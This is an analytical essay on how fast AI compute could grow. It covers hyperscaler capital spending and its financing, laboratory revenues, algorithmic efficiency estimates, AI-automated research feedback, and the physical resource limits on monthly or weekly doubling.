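More than half of the recent growth in new compute has come from growth in spending. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their capital expenditure (capex) as $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, which is growth of 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026.

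### Capex in 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected most of the figures below from the companies' results. Microsoft's growth rate comes from 张.

| Company | Capex in Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
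|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Spending is slightly above the 70% trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capex at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected in February. At 70% annual growth, capex would have reached about $204 billion by the third quarter. But the four companies' plans for the full year leave only $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, which would mean little or no growth from the third. Some of the money pays for more expensive memory, so capex can grow faster than the compute it buys.

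Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI across all companies to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. It reports that US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, twice its earlier share.

Amazon and Alphabet say they will spend considerably more in 2027, but neither has given a figure. Analysts' forecasts vary widely. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* gives forecasts from two banks, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives one from TrendForce, and Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* gives one from the credit rating agency Moody's.

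| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Capex in 2027 | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' AI capex | $1.2 trillion | 50% |
| Moody's | Five American hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $1 trillion | about 25% |

JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028, and the consensus in Vanguard's chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. That consensus is weak evidence about 2030, because analysts have recently been far too cautious. In January, their consensus for 2026 was about $485 billion, a third below the $730 billion they expected by July (The Next Web, 2026).

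### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mainly with cash from their other businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to capex (spending on property and equipment) and operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it invests) for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit at other dates moved that date about one quarter earlier or later.

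The third-quarter results suggest that capex overtook operating cash flow on schedule. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after capex, while Oracle fell $5.4 billion short, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). Alphabet fell $9.1 billion short, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports. Together, those three had a surplus of about $4 billion. Amazon's shortfall had averaged about $20 billion a quarter since January, and Meta also had a shortfall in the third quarter, so the five companies together almost certainly spent more than their operations brought in.

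Alphabet and Meta went into deficit earlier than Epoch AI had expected. Its trend lines had Alphabet doing so in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year. Part of Alphabet's deficit came from one-off costs, namely a European fine and inventory for the AI systems it sells.

These companies can still report profits because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, though they pay for it much sooner. Alphabet, for example, writes off its servers over six years. If capex and operating cash flow were equal now and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three.

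Bonds provide most of that outside money. JPMorgan expects AI-focused companies to issue $368 billion of investment-grade bonds (bonds judged unlikely to default) in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027. Riskier loans and securitised debt would bring the 2027 total to about $545 billion, or 39% of the capex JPMorgan forecasts for that year. The bank thinks debt markets would then be close to their limit.

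Companies are also selling shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion in shares and borrowed $28.7 billion. Oracle borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion in equity in its 2026 fiscal year. It expects capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, when it wants to fund its growth without outside money.

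Leases let a company use a data centre without paying for its construction up front. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Moody's calculates that the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026 and $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which are not included in that debt figure. The commitments include about $1 trillion of data centre leases that have not started. Moody's believes most of the companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow their spending.

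Chip suppliers help finance their own customers. Nvidia has invested in AI developers and in cloud companies that buy its chips, so some of the money it invests returns as sales. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* warns that customers might have to delay or reduce capital spending if Nvidia stopped these deals.

Other suppliers guarantee loans. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. As the systems arrive, a company created for this deal borrows the money to buy them and leases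 them to Anthropic for five years.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. Broadcom would then cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no guarantee and is repaid last. Developers of five data centres borrowed another $15.2 billion, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

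Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories' compute. The deals show that investors will lend tens of billions of dollars against a young company's future revenue. But Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion, more than JPMorgan expects all AI companies to borrow in 2027. The guarantors also earn money from the AI boom, so a collapse in demand would weaken them just when lenders needed the guarantees.

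### What the laboratories spend and earn

The laboratories rent most of their compute, so their payments help hyperscalers recover their capex. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At those rates, Anthropic's spending doubles every six months and OpenAI's about every seven and a half months.

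Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. Its quarterly spending was reportedly about $3 billion at the start of 2026, and it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend about three times as much, $50 billion, in 2026.

A laboratory can increase its spending this quickly partly because it can rent chips that already exist. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. This gave Anthropic much more compute but added little to the world's total.

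Revenue has grown even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. These totals mix two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

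### Why longer lead times could slow spending

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that spending growth will slow even if investors remain interested in AI. Because the returns are uncertain and the costs enormous, investors prefer to expand in stages. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Each larger stage also takes longer to build, so investors wait longer to see what it earns.

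| Main constraint | Investment by one laboratory | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
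| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

Spending growth slows if each tenfold increase takes longer than the last. If one tenfold increase took two years, spending would double every seven months. If the next took three years, the doubling time would rise to 11 months, and if the one after that took four years, it would rise to more than 14 months.

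Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, cutting average growth to about 50% a year and lengthening the doubling time from ten and a half months to 20. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so a single project at the larger scale would need less than two years of extra lead time. The delay reaches five years only if the waits accumulate from one stage to the next.

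Epoch AI is fairly confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. It estimates that each tenfold increase adds eight months of delay, but considers four months plausible. Investors might not need to wait for finished products if they could use better benchmarks to predict what a model would earn. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and developers could apply for permits before they have raised the money. Robots might eventually speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so lead times can be much shorter, but builders have yet to match that speed at gigawatt scale.

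The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the essay, and hyperscaler capex grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October that new compute worldwide has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Investors paid for each stage before the previous one had finished. Coding agents brought in large revenues on chips already running, which gave investors evidence long before new sites opened. Anthropic also split its project across five data centres, so builders could work on all of them at once.

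However, one year of fast growth can't refute a forecast for 2035, and delays have begun to affect spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. JPMorgan says much of the 2027 build-out is already funded, so money raised in 2027 will mainly pay for 2028. Companies that commit this far ahead could find it hard to cut spending quickly if revenue disappoints.

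### The case for much larger investment

Some economic models imply that current spending is far too low. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, the best investment now would be $25 trillion, about 25 times the AI capex expected for 2026 and nearly a quarter of a year's world output. If AI could do most of the work people do, extra compute could produce enough to repay even this investment.

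Epoch AI's essay calls the result dubious. GATE does not explicitly include the time needed to build data centres and chip factories, and real investors don't know what returns additional compute will bring. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. GATE is useful for estimating how much investment could be worthwhile if AI automated most work, but not for determining whether anyone could raise or spend that much.

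Current demand is better evidence for faster spending. The Epoch Brief reports that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve them is growing three- to fourfold. Microsoft says demand still exceeds its supply. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, and that of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48%.

Shareholders were less enthusiastic about the cost. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, although slower growth in search advertising also worried investors. Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4% in extended trading.

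### What it would take to double capex every year

Even doubling capex every year would shorten the doubling time for new compute by only about a month. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes that computing speed per dollar improves 30% to 50% a year.

| Growth in capex a year | Capex in 2028 | Capex in 2030 | Doubling time for new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 21 to 32 months |
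| 25% | $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 13 to 17 months |
| 70% | $2.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 9 to 10.5 months |
| 100% | $4 trillion | $16 trillion | 7.6 to 8.7 months |

If JPMorgan is right that capex will level off in 2028, the doubling time will get much longer. Chips would still improve and the installed total would still grow, but the compute added each year would take about two years or more to double.

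Capex that doubled every year would reach $16 trillion in 2030. If companies depreciated each purchase over six years, their depreciation that year would be about $5.3 trillion. AI revenue would have to cover that, plus electricity, staff and any return on the investment. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. To cover depreciation alone, revenue would have to grow about 26-fold in four years, or 2.3-fold a year.

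OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that, but from a much smaller base. You and Bye calculate that if the leading AI labs' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow within six years or AI will reshape the whole economy.

Raising the cash would be harder than earning the revenue, because companies have to pay for chips and buildings before they earn anything from them. If the world economy grew 3% a year, $16 trillion would be about 13% of its output in 2030. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to factories, so AI would need about half of all investment.

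Faster economic growth would do little to prolong the doubling of capex. If the world economy grew 3% a year, capex that doubled every year would go from 1% of world output to 10% in about three and a half years. If the economy grew 30% a year, it would take less than two years longer. Capex could double every year and stay at 1% of world output only if output also doubled every year.

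## How much more software can get from the same chips

Effective compute can grow without new chips, factories or power plants if developers learn to reach the same performance with less computation. Doubling it every month would require 12 doublings a year. Chips add about 1.3 at the present rate, so algorithmic efficiency would have to add the other 10.7, which is a 1,600-fold improvement a year. Most estimates of the current improvement lie between twofold and tenfold a year.

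### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from models with known release dates, training compute and test scores. They work out how much less compute newer models need to reach a given score.

A single test rarely covers enough years, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

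score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A second equation relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 models, because the models in each family differ in size but share methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

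The result depends heavily on k, because the less compute affects capability, the more of the improvement must come from software. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold.

An earlier estimate was lower. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and other researchers fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold each year, but concluded that better methods had still contributed less than the growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year based on falling prices.

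Estimates of how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes each level of capability and fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The median line implies a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the author prefers the median because a few unusual models distort the average.

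A follower can train a small model on a larger one's answers, an advantage the leader doesn't have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast the leading developers' effective compute can grow. In the same article, Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

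| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6x (1–50x) | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10x (2–50x) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2 to 2.9 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from patchy data on training compute and from researchers' assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, some of the improvement the study attributed to compute could have come from better methods.

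The high estimates are also hard to square with how model designs have changed. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the improvement came from better training data. He thinks Llama 2 probably still knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this view, efficiency rose partly because developers stopped using compute to teach models things nobody wanted them to know.

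### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. At a small scale, a Transformer with all the improvements they tested was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the gains measured for each improvement would have given 21.7 times, so estimates that multiply the gains from separate innovations can be far too high.

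The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, reaching 29-fold at the better of two performance levels. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, the gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiplied it by 2.6. The total is 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate.

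The two largest changes account for 88% of the doublings in that total, and they became so valuable only because developers kept using more compute. If training runs had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would have measured much slower software progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

The LSTM experiments used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also leave out better data and everything since 2023, including reasoning training. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than methods that need larger runs do.

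Because efficiency gains depend on scale, effective compute also has no single growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so its growth rate relative to the Transformer is zero.

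### What happens if AI does the research

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. If each improvement makes them better researchers, software progress could speed up even with a fixed number of chips. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do research twice as fast. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much new research as the last, but the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

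| r | Change in doubling time at each step | Length of the sixth doubling | When the next doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 months | Never |
| 1 | None | 4 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.2 months | After 12 doublings and 27 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1.3 months | After 6 doublings and 15 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 weeks | After 4 doublings and 10 months |

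An r of 1.5 almost reproduces the 80% curve described at the start. Progress fades if r is 0.7, but at 1.5 it heads towards infinity until something outside the calculation stops it.

The table is also based on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide their work and combine the results. If doubling the number of researchers raised their output only 1.4-fold, progress would slow even with an r of 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 13% longer than the last, instead of 21% less time.

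Researchers can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. Its figure for research effort is based on yearly growth of two- to threefold in the laboratories' staff and about threefold in chips. If efficiency grew only 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, r would be 0.7. If it grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.1. Uncertainty about past efficiency growth alone therefore means that r could be above or below 1.

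Published estimates of r also lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that these estimates are too low because they assume only threefold growth in efficiency. Their correction makes acceleration more likely. However, if much of the extra efficiency came from larger training runs, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips couldn't reproduce it.

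Eth and Davidson's historical estimates don't suggest that software progress would accelerate with a fixed human workforce. Cunningham and colleagues read them as evidence that acceleration would need another feedback loop, such as AI taking over the research.

### Why experiments may hold research back

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the number of chips stayed fixed while AI labour multiplied, researchers could be left waiting for experiments.

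How much this would slow them depends on whether better researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include a formula for an intermediate case:

research effort = E^(1 − α) × L^α

E is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the relative importance of labour. If E stays fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, progress accelerates only when α × r is greater than 1. In a laboratory that spends its money efficiently, α equals labour's share of research spending. Epoch AI has estimated that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If α is one third, r would have to exceed 3, and even tenfold yearly growth in efficiency implies a lower r.

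That formula still lets labour replace some compute. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers would eventually add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in 2025, using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a small test reliably predicts how a method will work in a large model, each gain in efficiency lets researchers run more tests. But if they have to test near full scale, larger models will use up the compute saved.

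The main model in Whitfill and colleagues goes further and leaves labour out, so that only experiments produce better algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ is the return to running more experiments at once. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of efficiency.

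They applied this to the time horizon that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. If OpenAI's compute follows the company's own projections to 2030, agents in their model reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

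As a test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope between compute and time horizon, both on logarithmic scales, explained about 91% of the variation within families. That supports their assumption about how training compute affects capability, but leaves open whether AI labour can replace experiments. They say their model rules out a self-sustaining software loop by assumption. Past data can't easily settle whether AI labour can replace experiments either, because the laboratories' staff and compute grew together.

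If this model were correct and all compute kept doubling every nine months, effective compute would double every four and a half months with an r of 1. Doubling every month would require an r of about 8.

In a reasonable reply to the objection, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers have favoured methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute. If the supply were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the best methods look unimpressive in small tests.

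AI might also choose experiments better than people do. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its Claude models with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Better choices would let a laboratory learn more from each experiment, but nobody has measured how much compute this saves. Randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to research teams would give the strongest evidence, but it would be expensive.

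### Signs of faster research in 2026

AI is making some research tasks faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the same quarter, the developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that Epoch AI classes as very high effort on 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

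OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, and in August researchers ran a record number of experiments per person. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's available compute had also grown, which makes the record number of experiments harder to interpret. The company expects the overall pace of research to increase less than these measures.

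Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether such gains are large enough to sustain themselves. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With an r of 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points make AI good enough to double total research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

They compared this threshold with the progress of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain would be 4% per point.

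Their conclusion that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" depends partly on the estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. With tenfold growth, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, less than the 9% implied by the staff survey. But by their conversion, tenfold growth would add 15 points a year to the index, more than the 14 the best models have recently gained each year from software and compute together. Current progress would therefore be self-sustaining only if software had produced nearly all the recent gains and the staff had not overestimated their productivity much.

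Agents may also run out of easy improvements. METR asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single agent run, and newer agents might do better.

The capabilities index is a poor test for the feedback loop. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024, before laboratories had useful coding agents. Their method should detect a twofold acceleration within about three months, but it also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvements could begin to compound before any acceleration becomes visible,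 so the index could also miss the start of the loop. The paper's measure compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and that balance can change at any level of capability.

The balance has probably been shifting toward acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect each extra point of capability to add more to research than earlier points did. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests researchers found the agents worth the compute.

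### How long software could sustain monthly doubling

In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute now doubles 3.9 times a year. Tripling that rate would give 11.7 doublings a year, or almost one a month. Both forecasts predate most of the 2026 evidence, so they are probably somewhat low.

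A burst of progress could end quickly if AI improved only part of the training process. Suppose two steps each use half the compute, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency would only about double, and the other step would then use nearly all the compute. Some software is also limited by the chip itself, since a program that already reaches 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

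Small-scale results from Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of how much efficiency researchers could gain without more compute. The changes they tested raised efficiency 7.9-fold, or about three doublings. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, or a little over six doublings. Human researchers took about a decade to make these improvements. If automated researchers made the same gain again in six months, effective compute could double every month during that time.

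To use the improvements, developers would also have to train new models. A three-month training run can't fully benefit from methods that researchers discover in its last month. Starting a new one-month run every month would solve that problem, but each run would have only a third as much physical compute, a loss of 1.6 doublings.

A reasonable guess is therefore that a burst of software progress would bring three to six doublings, at one a month, while chips keep doubling every nine months. Such a burst would probably require AI to do most of the research with little human help, which the agents of 2026 could not yet do. A longer burst would need both large improvements that work without more compute and an r high enough to overcome the shortage of experiments. Current estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out a longer burst, but they don't make one likely.

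## What a one-month or one-week doubling would require

Compute would grow 4,096-fold in a year if it doubled every month, and about 4.5 × 10^15-fold if it doubled every week. According to Epoch AI, new compute grew about sixfold in 2023, the fastest year on record.

### How much each source would have to grow

Better chips would contribute very little to a one-month doubling. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 49% a year, which is 0.58 doublings. Doubling every month means 12 doublings a year, so spending would have to grow about 2,750-fold in a year to supply the other 11.4. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate only widens this to between 2,500-fold and 3,000-fold.

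Effective compute is a slightly easier target because software progress counts too. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, spending has to grow about 900-fold.

| | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed in a year | 12 | 52 |
| Supplied by price-performance (1.49x a year) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Supplied by software (3x a year), for effective compute only | 1.58 | 1.58 |
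| Growth in spending needed for physical compute | 2,750x | 3 × 10^15x |
| Growth in spending needed for effective compute | about 900x | 10^15x |

For physical compute to double every month, spending would have to rise 93% a month. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. After 12 months at that pace of growth, companies would be spending at a rate of $2,750 trillion a year, about 25 times the world's annual economic output.

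Even the fastest-growing AI company has grown far more slowly than this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that a company whose revenue tripled every quarter would grow about 80-fold in a year, and considers that almost certainly unsustainable. Monthly doubling would require the entire industry's spending to grow by 34 times that factor in a year.

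If compute doubled every month while spending kept growing 70% a year, a dollar would have to buy about 2,400 times as much computing speed after one year. Nvidia's chips took nine years to improve 37-fold. Even if chips were free and ran at the estimated CMOS efficiency limit, an operation would be only about 2,300 times cheaper. One year of monthly doubling would therefore use up all the improvement that CMOS chips are likely to allow.

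Effective compute could come closer to doubling monthly if everything went well. It would double about every seven weeks if, in one year, capex doubled, price-performance improved 91% as it did in 2025, and software became 50 times as efficient, which is the top of Ho's range for all stages of training. With Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress, it would double about every ten weeks.

### How soon growth would reach a ceiling

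Growth this fast would soon use up the available resources. The table shows how many times AI compute could double before using up each one, assuming that chips keep their present speed, price and power use.

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Over the Earth's whole disc, this amounts to about 174,000 terawatts (TW), where one terawatt is 1,000 GW. The Earth reflects about 30% of this light and absorbs the rest.

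| Resource | AI's use at the start | Total available | Doublings | Time at one a month | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 12% | 100% | 3.1 | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| World output | $1 trillion a year | about $110 trillion a year | 6.8 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| World electricity generation | 30 GW | 3.7 TW | 6.9 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| World energy use | 30 GW | about 20 TW | 9.4 | 9 months | 9 weeks |
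| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 30 GW | about 121,000 TW | 22 | 22 months | 22 weeks |
| Total output of the Sun | 30 GW | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 53.5 | 4.5 years | 1 year |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging would run out first. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the supply of both in 2025. If that use doubled every month, it would take up the rest in less than five days. Moving all DRAM production to HBM would delay the memory limit by only about two months.

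Large errors in the inputs change the date only slightly. If a starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling, which is a month or a week. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales database are about that wide. The 30 GW estimate is for the end of 2025. At recent growth rates, AI chips would have needed more than 50 GW by November 2026, which leaves six doublings instead of seven before they use all the world's electricity.

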